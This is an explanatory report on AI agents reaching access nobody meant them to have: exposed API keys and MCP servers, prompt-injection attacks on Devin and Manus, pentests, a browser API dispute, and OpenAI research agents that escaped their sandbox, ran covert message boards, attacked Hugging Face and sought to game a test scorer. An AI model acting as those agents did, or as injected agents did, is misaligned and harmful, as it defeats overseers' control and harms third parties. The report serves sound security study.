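A website that displays a Google map includes an API key in its code. Google uses the key to identify which customer's project to bill, and anyone who views the page's source can read it. For more than a decade, Google told developers that these keys were not secrets. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon found that thousands of them had also started working for Gemini, Google's family of AI models.

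Suppose a company publishes a key for its maps on its website, as Google instructs. Three years later, an employee switches on Gemini in the same Google Cloud project to test an internal prototype. From then on, Gemini accepts the published key unless someone has restricted it to particular services. By default, new keys had no such restriction, and Google sent no warning when an old key gained access. A stranger who copied the key from the website could read files the company had uploaded to Gemini and run up charges on its account.

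This is an especially pure case of drift, because neither the key nor the website changed. When the employee started a prototype, anyone holding the key gained access to Gemini, though nobody had decided to give strangers that access. A review of the key on the day the company created it would have found nothing wrong, whereas the PocketOS token had too many rights from the start.

Leon's team searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys that could access Gemini. The keys' owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a product's public website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The team used it to request a list of available models, and the API returned the list. This kind of test shows that a key works, but not whether its owner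 had stored anything private.

Leon's team reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google replied that this was intended behaviour. Customers had always been able to restrict their keys, which gives that answer some merit, but a customer who published a key in 2020 had no reason to guard it against a service that did not yet exist. After the team sent examples from Google's own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December and soon began blocking exposed keys from Gemini. It also planned to notify owners of leaked keys and to limit new keys from AI Studio, its site for Gemini developers, to Gemini alone. On 2 February 2026 Google was still working on the underlying cause.

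### Tool lists that any caller can read

Consoles that companies wrote for their own engineers used to be hard to find in bulk, because scanners had no common pattern to search for. MCP weakens that protection, since every MCP server accepts the same opening message and, unless it requires a login, returns its tool list to anyone who requests it. Of the servers Censys found, 48.3% had a tool list that matched no other server's in the data. Many of these were probably custom-made, but the same generic probe identified all of them.

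One of them was named mac-bridge and appeared to run on someone's personal laptop. It listed tools for running commands, automating applications and reading the clipboard. Its owner presumably wanted an agent to have these tools. Censys could learn what the software offered from the list alone, and so could an attacker.

Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* compares an exposed MCP server with an ordinary API left open. An API's owner may publish a description of it, but MCP builds the description into the protocol, so a single program can query every server in the world. Attackers are already looking for these servers. The SANS Internet Storm Center recorded correctly formed MCP opening messages from 49 different addresses, more than for any other kind of probe in the same data.

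A readable tool list is harmless if the server refuses to run the tools for strangers. The danger comes from servers that hold a credential for another system, such as a database, and use it for every caller, which is known as the confused deputy problem. Wiz found one server that gave out the balance of a named person's retirement account without a login. Another gave access to an internal issue tracker containing security cases and passwords. The other system receives a valid request with the usual credential, so no failed login raises an alarm.

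Some servers offer an entire agent as a single tool, and the agent can run commands on the machine behind it. In one of Wiz's tests of such an agent, the model's own judgement was the only safeguard against strangers using the machine. The agent refused a direct request for cloud credentials but handed them over when the researchers described the task as routine maintenance.

### How many MCP servers are exposed?

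On 28 April 2026, Censys counted 12,520 open MCP services at 8,758 internet addresses. By 6 May its data contained more than 21,000. Censys had started looking for MCP only on 24 April, so an unknown part of the increase came from finding servers that were already there.

Censys matched tool names against text patterns to identify the 687 services that offered control over a system. The count may therefore include services whose tools do something else and miss services whose tools run commands under innocent names. Censys found only about 90 tools with names as plain as "run_command" or "shell_exec". Another 1,056 services appeared to give direct access to databases. Censys warns that some of the listed tools may not work or may ask for a separate password.

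Wiz read servers' tool lists and also called tools that only read data. It found MCP in 80% of the cloud environments it studied. About one in six of those, or about 13% of all the environments, exposed at least one server. Of the exposed servers, about 70% gave their full tool list to an anonymous caller, about 42% returned real data when the researchers called a tool, and about 10% led to a sensitive system. If all the servers that returned data also listed their tools, about two in five of the servers that listed tools returned no data. These servers may have refused the call, been broken, or offered only tools that write or delete, which Wiz deliberately did not call. Wiz does not report the number of servers, so the precision of these percentages is unknown.

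*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) measured how many servers require a login. The team collected 28,715 candidates from two search engines for internet-connected machines, sent each an MCP opening message, and found 7,973 live servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any login. Another 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard in which a user logs in to a service and the service issues a limited token to the program acting for that user.

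Zhou and colleagues then looked at a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

A login can also be faulty. The team tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. In 96.6% of the servers, the flaws concerned how new client programs register automatically, which can let an attacker pose as a trusted application. However, the researchers could test only servers that allowed automatic registration, and they had to leave out 316 because of strict company access controls, so the best-protected servers were the least likely to be in the sample.

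| Survey | Servers | What the researchers tested | What they did not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12,520 | Whether a server answers strangers, and what it lists | Whether any tool works |
| Wiz | Not stated | Tool lists and calls that read data | Calls that write or delete |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | Whether a server asks for a login; the quality of the login on 119 | The tools of most open servers |

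Other surveys give very different shares, partly because they measure different things. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports that all 119 servers in a hand-checked sample listed their tools without a login, but the search had looked for servers that answered anonymous requests. (These are not the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested.) *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth in July 2026. The comparable figure in Zhou and colleagues' data would be about 70%. Servers without OAuth may still require a login, since they can use a fixed key instead. In the most recent tally, *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, Aleinikov (2026) reports that 53% of 8,774 remote servers required no login. The tally comes from a personal blog that uses data from a server directory, so it is weak evidence that the situation has worsened since May.

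The totals also go out of date quickly. *Exposed by Design* confirmed 640 servers but could no longer find 41.6% of them three days later. It takes this as a sign that people deploy servers without a security review, but short-lived tests and changing cloud addresses would produce the same result.

Broad verdicts on whether a server is "risky" are even less reliable. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a July 2026 study which found that existing scanners labelled 96.89% of MCP servers as risky and concluded that this signal was unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. A scanner can settle the much narrower question of whether a server answers without a login by trying to connect without one.

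### Why do Censys and Wiz disagree about protocol versions?

MCP versions are named by date. The first, 2024-11-05, had no rules for logging in. Version 2025-03-26 introduced OAuth, and two more versions followed in June and November 2025. Censys reports that 89.4% of the services it found used the March 2025 version. Wiz reports that nearly all the exposed servers it found still used the first version, which it considers part of the reason they had no login.

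The most likely explanation is that each company's result reflects the version its own scanner proposed. A client starts an MCP connection by proposing a version. Under the MCP specification, a server that supports that version must reply with it, and otherwise replies with another version it supports. Many servers support several versions, and one that supports both the 2024 and March 2025 versions will reply with whichever of them a scanner proposes. One of the probes that the SANS Internet Storm Center recorded proposed the March 2025 version, 2025-03-26.

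Censys's other figures fit this explanation. Only 1.7% of the services it found reported either of the two newest versions, which had been available for about ten and five months. That would be surprising if servers were reporting the newest version they support, but not if they were agreeing to an older one that Censys had proposed. The 8.3% that answered with the 2024 version would then be servers that support nothing later. Neither company says which version its probe proposed, so this is an inference. Someone could test it by proposing different versions to the same servers.

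The version a server uses is a poor guide to its security. Even the later versions let the server's owner decide whether to require a login, and an owner can put a login in front of a server that uses the oldest version. Wiz's direct tests of what servers returned to strangers are much better evidence.

### Is "spotlight-mcp" a local debugging tool?

The second most common server name in Censys's data was "spotlight-mcp", with 343 services. The name almost certainly refers to Spotlight, a program from Sentry, which sells error-tracking software. Sentry's *Spotlight* describes the program as a local development tool that shows a programmer errors, logs and performance data while an application runs. Sentry designed it to collect everything, including personal data, on the assumption that only the developer would see it. If the identification is right, strangers could reach hundreds of copies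 of a tool meant for a developer's own machine.

Censys lists only the name and the count, and anyone can give a server any name. It also doesn't report what data the services held, and a copy that had received no errors would have no error data to expose.

How the copies came to be online is unclear. Sentry warns users of one of its toolkits that a Spotlight connection added by hand will be active in every environment, not only during development. This could send data from a live application to Spotlight, much as a developer's test settings can carry Spring Boot Actuator's open endpoints into production. But Spotlight would accept connections from the internet only if a separate network setting, a proxy or a tunnel allowed it.

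### Servers that are public on purpose, and decoys

Many open MCP servers are probably open on purpose. The most common server names Censys found include a news extractor, with 262 services, and a weather server, with 69. Most of the 411 services for financial trading only supply data such as share prices. A login would add little to a server that gives out public information, and Wiz also says that many servers allow anonymous access by design.

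Censys also found a server whose name suggested a company's production system and which offered database settings and API keys. None of the data looked genuine, and Censys concluded that the server was most likely a decoy or a deliberate test. Another server was openly labeled malicious and seems to have been built as a demonstration.

These points greatly reduce the number of servers that matter. If Wiz's 10% applied to Censys's 12,520 services, about 1,250 would lead to a sensitive system. The real figure is probably lower, because Wiz examined companies' cloud environments, while Censys also counted hobby projects and decoys. But Wiz did find exposed servers at Fortune 500 companies, and the customer database that Zhou and colleagues found was real.

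A scan also cannot show whether anyone meant a server to be public. A weather service and a forgotten internal tool look the same from outside until someone uses them, and only their owners know which one they meant to publish. The security company Tenable allows for this in its scanner, which reports an open MCP server as information rather than as a flaw. Tenable asks the owner to confirm that the access is expected and exposes nothing sensitive (*MCP Server Unauthenticated Access*, 2025).

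## How do developer tools end up in an agent's own toolset?

Strangers could use MCP Inspector because its developers had left out a login, but product teams give agents many other developer tools on purpose. An agent that writes software needs most of what a programmer needs, and giving it the programmer's tools is quicker than building narrower ones.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding harnesses. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines long and has a single tool, the command line. Its developers report scores on a standard bug-fixing test in the same range as those of far larger systems, though the systems used different models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools and loads some of them only when it needs them. According to its *Agent SDK overview*, Anthropic also offers Claude Code's tools as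 a library for building other agents. A team building any kind of agent can therefore start with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code.

A tool that is safe for a programmer can be dangerous when a model calls it. The programmer decides when to use the tool and usually knows who asked. A model chooses its calls based on all the text it receives, which may include a stranger's web page or bug report. An attacker can plant instructions in that text, a technique called prompt injection. If the tool runs without anyone's approval, the attacker can in effect operate it.

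In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger published a report about such weaknesses every day, covering products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, GitHub and others. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises the first half of the series. Two of Rehberger's reports that summer concern tools that can expose part of an agent's machine to the internet.

### Devin's expose_port tool

Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, works on its own machine. Users can give it a task through a chat service and leave it unsupervised. When Devin builds a website, the site at first runs only on that machine. The expose_port tool opens one of the machine's ports to the internet and returns a public web address, so the user can try the site and comment on it.

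Devin's expose_port tool required no human approval. Its description told Devin to make sure that published apps did not use local backends (the services and data behind a site), but Rehberger saw no technical control enforcing this, such as a limit on who could connect. *AI Kill Chain in Action*, a report on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a test in which Devin visited a website with planted instructions. Devin refused at first, but complied after Rehberger divided the instructions between two pages. It started a small web server that displayed its files, published the server with expose_port and leaked the address to him.

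Rehberger reported the problem to Cognition on 6 April 2025. The company acknowledged the report within days but did not answer later questions about a fix, so Rehberger published after more than 120 days. He had recommended that users approve such operations outside the chat, so that a manipulated model would have no part in the confirmation.

Since Devin can also start new servers, this one declared tool covers almost any file that Devin can read.

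### Manus and its code editor

Manus, a general-purpose agent from the startup Butterfly Effect, had a similar tool called deploy_expose_port. Its machine also ran VS Code Server, a browser-based code editor. The editor required a password, but it was stored in a settings file on the same machine.

Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes a test in which Rehberger asked Manus to summarise a PDF with instructions planted at the end. Manus made the editor's port public, read the password from the settings file and sent the address and password to Rehberger's server, all without requiring approval. Rehberger then logged in and had full control of the machine, including its documents and any secrets stored there. The password would have stopped a stranger who had found only the port, but it could not protect the editor from an agent that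 could read the settings file.

Rehberger reported the problem to the Manus team on 1 June 2025 through its support email, the only channel he could find. They exchanged messages, but when he published his findings it was still unclear whether the company would fix anything. He suggested, among other things, letting only preset internet addresses connect to a published port. The user could still open the site, so the tool would remain mostly as useful as before.

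Willison thinks vendors mostly left flaws alone when fixing them would have made the product much less useful. That only partly explains these two tools. An approval click would interrupt an agent that people value for working unattended, but limiting who can connect would not.

### Two penetration tests of proprietary agents

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed proprietary products. The researchers also asked the development teams what protections they had relied on, which outside researchers can rarely do.

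One product was an assistant that fixed bugs in GitHub repositories. When a developer tagged a bug report, the assistant read it, examined a copy of the code and proposed a fix. It could run commands from an approved list, which its developers had built from commands that came up often in benchmark runs, leaving out those they considered dangerous. Benchmark runs show which commands are useful to an agent, but not everything those commands can do. Some approved commands had little-known features that start other programs, so the assistant could run almost anything.

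Anyone who could open a bug report could include instructions that were not visible on the displayed page. A repository owner who then tagged the report would unknowingly start the attack. In an isolated copy of the product, the testers took control of the assistant's container and found that it could reach internal resources, including cloud storage with copies of other repositories. The product's monitoring would not have raised an alarm, because the activity came from a trusted internal service. The development team had argued that a user who tags a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", but the user was asking for help with one bug.

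The other product was a platform where customers design, test and publish chatbots. Customers could write their own tools in Python and test them with any input through a debug interface. The interface ran the code on the provider's servers without involving the model, so any safeguards in the model had no effect. Even when the testers asked the model itself for a program that would give them remote control, it identified the code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway.

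The container held certificates, the addresses of internal services and data left over from earlier sessions, so one customer might have read another's data. The developers had set few restrictions because they thought of the platform as a place for experiments and expected customers to add safeguards before putting an agent to real use. But those experiments were already running on the provider's own infrastructure.

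Eykholt and colleagues conclude that proprietary agents have weaknesses similar to those of open-source ones, despite stricter reviews. Two products are too few to show how common this is. The interviews are more informative because they show that each team had relied on someone else for protection: the user who applied the tag, the existing cloud security or the customer.

### The dispute over Comet's command API

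Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, in July 2025. Mainstream browsers stop websites and extensions from running arbitrary commands on the user's computer. Perplexity was planning to let Comet's assistant use MCP servers on that computer, so the browser needed a way to start them. In September 2025 TestingCatalog, a site that tracks unreleased software features, found support for local MCP servers in development builds and noted that it was not yet live.

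On 19 November SquareX, a browser security company, published *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, which warned that an extension built into Comet could use the interface to run any command on the computer without the user's permission. Comet's list of extensions omitted this one and a second one for analytics, and users could not disable either. According to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, only pages on perplexity.ai could communicate with the two extensions. An attacker would have had to compromise such a page, tamper with the connection or impersonate an extension. SquareX demonstrated an attack by manually installing a fake analytics extension, with the browser in developer mode, and using it to run ransomware.

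Perplexity called SquareX's attack research "fake security research" in a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*. It said a person had carried out the crucial steps in the video. It also denied that Comet acted without consent, saying that users set up local MCP servers themselves, specify the command to run and confirm any later commands. SquareX replied that its researchers had never seen a confirmation prompt and that the attack had worked on every copy of Comet for macOS and Windows.

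After SquareX published its findings, Perplexity disabled the interface in an unannounced update. SquareX told TechRadar, for *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*, that the demonstration now produced the message "Local MCP is not enabled". Perplexity confirmed the change and attributed it to an "abundance of caution". In February 2026, TestingCatalog's *Perplexity tests Messages integration and usage credits* still listed Comet's options for connecting to MCP servers as unreleased.

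The companies still disagree about whether the interface itself checked for consent. Both could be right if Comet asked for consent on the screen where a user adds a server, but not when an extension called the interface directly. SquareX also says it reported the issue to Perplexity on 4 November and heard nothing, while Perplexity says it received a link to a document it could not open and got no reply when it asked for access.

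Perplexity has a good case that the demonstrated attack was difficult. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, another security company, told Security Buzz that the attack had to clear "a significant bar" (*Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security*). Perplexity also knew of no attacks on users. But SquareX's main concern was how much power the interface gave anyone who got that far, and the difficulty of the attack does not address that concern.

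### Browser debugging, the deliberate case

In September 2025 Google released a public preview of an MCP server that lets coding agents use Chrome DevTools, the part of the Chrome browser in which web developers inspect a page's code, network traffic and performance. Google wrote in *Chrome DevTools (MCP) for your AI agent* (2025) that agents had until then been "programming with a blindfold on", since they could not see what their code did in a browser. It announced a stable version in May 2026 in *Streamline your AI coding workflow with Chrome DevTools for agents 1.0* (2026). Agents can now imitate a phone or a slow connection, check a page for accessibility problems and take snapshots of the page's memory to find leaks.

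By default, the agent works in a fresh copy of Chrome. In December 2025, Google let it connect to the browser the developer is already using. This helps with faults on pages behind a company login, because the developer can sign in, reproduce the fault and let the agent investigate. Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* warns that the agent also gains access to every open tab and to the cookies that keep the developer logged in to other sites. The agent can therefore act in accounts unrelated to the fault.

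Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) explains that a developer must turn on remote debugging and then approve each session in a dialog before an agent can debug the browser. Chrome displays a banner while the session lasts. But the approval covers the whole session, so a developer who lets an agent inspect one dashboard also gives it access to the rest of the browser profile.

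Websites can give agents their own debugging tools. Google's *Expose custom application states to AI agents with third-party tools* describes how developers can publish functions that reveal a page's internal state. An agent discovers these functions automatically when the page loads. One example function returns the site's feature flags, which turn features on or off for particular users, so an agent can check whether someone who reports a fault belongs to an experimental group. In another example, a checkout total looks wrong, so the agent reads the order from the database and finds an error in the server's tax calculation. The agent doesn't need a database password because the request uses the developer's existing login.

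The database example requires a debug endpoint on the site's server that accepts a table name and returns records from that table. Such an endpoint can disclose customer data, although Google describes it as safe because it is read-only. Any visitor can find the endpoint's address in the page's code. If that code moves from a test site to the public one, as Spring Boot's debug settings sometimes have, only the server's own access check protects the data, and Google's example leaves that check to the developer.

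### Internal features in Claude Code

Software shipped to customers can contain code for features that only the company's staff know about. Outsiders got to see such code on 31 March 2026, after Anthropic accidentally included an internal debugging file in an update of Claude Code. The file led to the program's full source, about 500,000 lines. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) quotes the company as calling this a packaging issue "caused by human error, not a security breach". Anthropic said the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

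The code contained dozens of flags for features that seemed finished but Anthropic had not released, including an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is idle. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that several of these flags were set to "false" when Anthropic built the published version, so the source code shows more features than customers could use. Such flags are a reason for anyone listing what an agent can do to check again after every update, because changing one setting may be enough to release a finished feature.

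Developers also found an undisclosed "undercover mode", which removes references to Anthropic and Claude Code when the agent contributes to public repositories. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* quotes developer Alex Kim, who objected that the mode makes the agent's work look human and noted that users can force it on but not off. *Inside Claude Code* suggests the mode has a narrower purpose, to let Anthropic test unannounced models without revealing them. Neither account establishes whose copies of Claude Code used the mode.

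Paz, a security researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the code might also reveal how Anthropic's internal APIs work, which could help skilled attackers get around safeguards. The risk is plausible, but Paz was not reporting an actual attack.

### Signs that a tool has changed hands

A new caller is often the first sign that a tool's use has changed. Kim (2026) recounts in *The Claude Code Source Leak* that other companies' coding tools had been using Claude Code's internal APIs to get Anthropic's Opus model at subscription prices. Ten days before the leak, Anthropic sent legal threats to one of them, OpenCode, which had to remove its built-in Claude login. Anthropic had a financial reason to look for these callers, but an owner may not notice a new caller that costs it nothing. A new caller isn't always a problem. Google, for example, gave agents its debugging tools on purpose and documented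 the change.

It also matters whether a person still approves each use and whether the agent can change that. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, stored its approval setting in a file it could edit, so a planted instruction could make it turn approval off. Claude Code asked for approval of most commands but exempted a few network diagnostics such as ping, which programmers use to test a connection. Rehberger showed that an agent could also use them to send private data to an outsider.

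Documentation tends to lag behind such changes. SquareX complained that the little documentation for Comet's interface covered only what Perplexity intended the feature to do, according to SiliconANGLE's *SquareX warns hidden API in Perplexity’s Comet browser enables full device takeover* (2025). The AI Agent Index's *Comet*, an entry in a public catalogue of agents based largely on companies' own documents, has the same gap. It lists Comet's action space as "Actions in the browser", but much further down, under known incidents, it mentions an interface that could run commands on the user's computer.

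## Do agents use access that nobody meant them to use?

Devin and Manus exposed their machines after a researcher planted instructions for them. At OpenAI, agents went beyond their intended access without any attacker. Between May and July 2026, while working on tasks OpenAI had set, they used a software package server as a message board and a route to the internet, and administered it themselves. Experiments with simpler tasks suggest that many models also take more access than they need for everyday work, such as checking a mailbox.

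### How a package server became a message board

JFrog's Artifactory stores and supplies software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy in the research environment where it trains and tests its agents, so the agents could install software from inside their sandboxes. Many agent runs shared one credential for it.

Agents could also leave files on the server. OpenAI dates the first stray file to 20 April 2026. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. In its recorded reasoning, it suggested that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents probing the server found notes like this one and added their own requests.

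The agents posted notes on this first message board using the credential that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, without relying on any software flaw. OpenAI's timeline calls this a "reader" credential, but it also let them post. Writing to Artifactory was therefore already part of these agents' action surface, although OpenAI had provided the server only to supply packages.

On 26 May, agents also began using the server to reach the internet. Their sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but Artifactory did, and a flaw in it let agents make it request outside web pages for them. They relied partly on information from the message board to do this. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.

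A month later, on 26 June, agents taking a cybersecurity test gained control of the server. They used the shared credential and a second flaw, in an old function for renewing credentials, to obtain administrator rights. They then created administrator accounts and installed add-ons that ran their commands on the server. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other systems. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.

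Heavy use by the agents knocked Artifactory offline late on 4 July. Responders then found an unauthorised account and the add-ons, shut the server down and had a rebuilt one running on 6 July. They removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted what agents could request. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance. They had not heard what one team saw in late May or what other responders saw in late June, and OpenAI doesn't explain why.

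The tests resumed on 7 July. Early the next day an agent reached the internet through the rebuilt server, and by the afternoon agents had started another message board, this time writing messages as folder names. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that agents could do this with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Artifactory isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another, so agents could see traces of one another's package requests even before they began leaving messages.

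OpenAI had trained its research model during the weeks when the first board and the internet route existed. The rebuild fixed known problems with the server and deleted the old notes, but it couldn't undo anything the model had learned in those weeks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents on the July board were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each agent receives a known flaw in a program and has to build an attack that retrieves secret text, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block such work, to measure the models' full ability.

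About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. About 700 of the board's users joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly.

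About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. The other 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers.

The attack began with credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally published. On 10 July an agent found 14 of them in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Agents then combined such credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

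OpenAI did not discover the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. Three days later, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its own systems, and within hours agents gained control of one of its clusters as well. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and made the connection. The staff disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI then removed Artifactory from this research environment.

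METR found that the main motive for the attack was to learn how the scoring program worked. Early reports, including Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's announcement, had described it as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Within hours of starting the board, agents had discovered how to generate the flags without carrying out the intended attacks. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would also check how they obtained each flag. They hoped that other runs of the test stored at Hugging Face would reveal how to pass this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

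The evidence for the July events is good but incomplete. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 agent transcripts. Most transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and they found mistakes in its work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that it removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the removals noted in the text. The investigation did not cover the events of May or OpenAI's response, so OpenAI's account is the only source for the early history of Artifactory.

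### Why did the agents look for other access?

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

For example, the agent that started the main July board was assigned a flaw that could not reveal the flag, because the program discarded the output the flaw affected. While looking for another way to get the flag, the agent noticed that it could create folders on Artifactory and that other agents were using the same server. About seven hours after creating its first folder, it used a folder name to ask them for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

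ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve with the intended flaw, a higher share than the 22% that no model has solved. Both figures could be right if models solved some of the "impossible" tasks by other means. Neither OpenAI nor ExploitGym's creators meant to include impossible tasks, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited.

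Impossible tasks also account for some of the earlier events. The agent that posted the note on 12 May needed a file that its sandbox couldn't reach. Four days earlier, another agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to reach the documents through Artifactory, one of the few tools it had. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

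OpenAI's agents were more likely to probe their sandboxes and join the message board the longer they could work. OpenAI gave them different limits on how much text they could produce while reasoning, some far above those in its products. An agent with a low limit may reach it before trying every legitimate approach, but one with a high limit can try them all and then has to try something else or stop.

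OpenAI's training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a copy of a social media site and make the post show a particular time. The site offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment and found that its browser was running with root rights, which give full control of a machine. It used them to change the time and received a positive reward. Whoever set up the browser presumably didn't mean it to be used to administer the machine, but the reward depended only on the result.

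In another case, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way into the place where the original was stored and copied it, which also earned a reward. OpenAI later searched the agents' recorded reasoning and found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The searches covered behaviour OpenAI already knew to look for, so they may have missed other kinds.

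The message board may have a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that some of them extended this habit to improvised channels. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply.

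These findings suggest that the agents' tasks and training contributed to the incident, along with weak network security. The flaws in Artifactory determined how far the agents got, but impossible tasks gave them a reason to search, and training had made their searches more likely to succeed. An agent with the same access and a solvable task might have installed its packages and finished.

### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have prevented it?

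OpenAI replies that its products run under different conditions. The research agents had short, generic standing instructions and lacked several of the protections that customers' agents have. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise outside systems while taking ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's instructions and harness could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI reports a similar reduction in preliminary experiments with the instructions and harness of Codex, its coding agent.

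OpenAI also reran some of the July transcripts through a second model that reviews risky tool calls in Codex. This reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. According to OpenAI, the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The results suggest that the software around a model matters a great deal, since the same model behaved very differently with a different harness and instructions. But OpenAI doesn't give the rate before the reduction, so it is unclear how many agents would still use access they weren't meant to have. Even a rare behaviour can matter when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once, and a single agent started the main July board. Instructions alone have a mixed record. According to METR, the ExploitGym instructions clearly told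 agents to use only the assigned flaw and warned that any other method would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and looked for ways around it.

Companies also often remove safeguards on purpose during research, because a test of a model's full hacking ability is less informative if a filter blocks the attempt. The sandbox and the services connected to it then have to provide the protection. OpenAI has since barred its riskiest research runs from reaching the internet, even indirectly. It is also isolating or replacing the services that these runs can still contact, and it plans to test the boundaries continuously.

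### Three experiments on ordinary requests

The agents at OpenAI had unusually hard tasks, long running times and few safeguards. Three studies from 2026 tested models on everyday requests instead. In each, researchers offered a model more access than the request needed and recorded how much access the model chose.

In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models used "skills" for email, online shopping and file management. Skills are written guides that tell an agent how to do a type of task and what it may do along the way. In the first part, each model chose one of 20 skills for a request. In the second, it received a suitable skill and the full list of tools for that field, and had to choose tools within the skill's written limits. The researchers ranked skills and tools on five levels, from viewing basic information to bulk changes and administration, but did not show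 the models these ranks.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a choice of six tools in each scenario. All six could complete the task, but three had higher privileges than necessary. For example, a tool that reads only a calendar can answer a question about a meeting, and so can one that also opens the user's email and files. The researchers then made calls to the lower-privilege tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. A model had up to five turns to retry, switch tools or stop.

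*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined how seven models handled requests for private data in eight fields, including banking and healthcare, with six tools in each field. An agent asked to "check my balance" needs only one call, but it may also fetch past transactions and card details. The researchers compared the tools each model called with the smallest set that the user's literal words required.

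| Study | Models | Requests | Measure | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, choice of skill | 10 | 600 | Share with too broad a skill or no usable answer | 35.5% to 52.7% |
| Li and colleagues, choice of tools | 10 | 1,543 | Share with tools beyond the minimum or no usable answer | 45.2% to 66.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | 11 | 544 | Share in which the model used a high-privilege tool before trying all the narrow ones | Under 10% to 64.9% |
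| Zhang and colleagues | 7 | 720 | Number of tools called, divided by the number needed | 1.18 to 2.39 |

### Convenience, failed calls and vague requests

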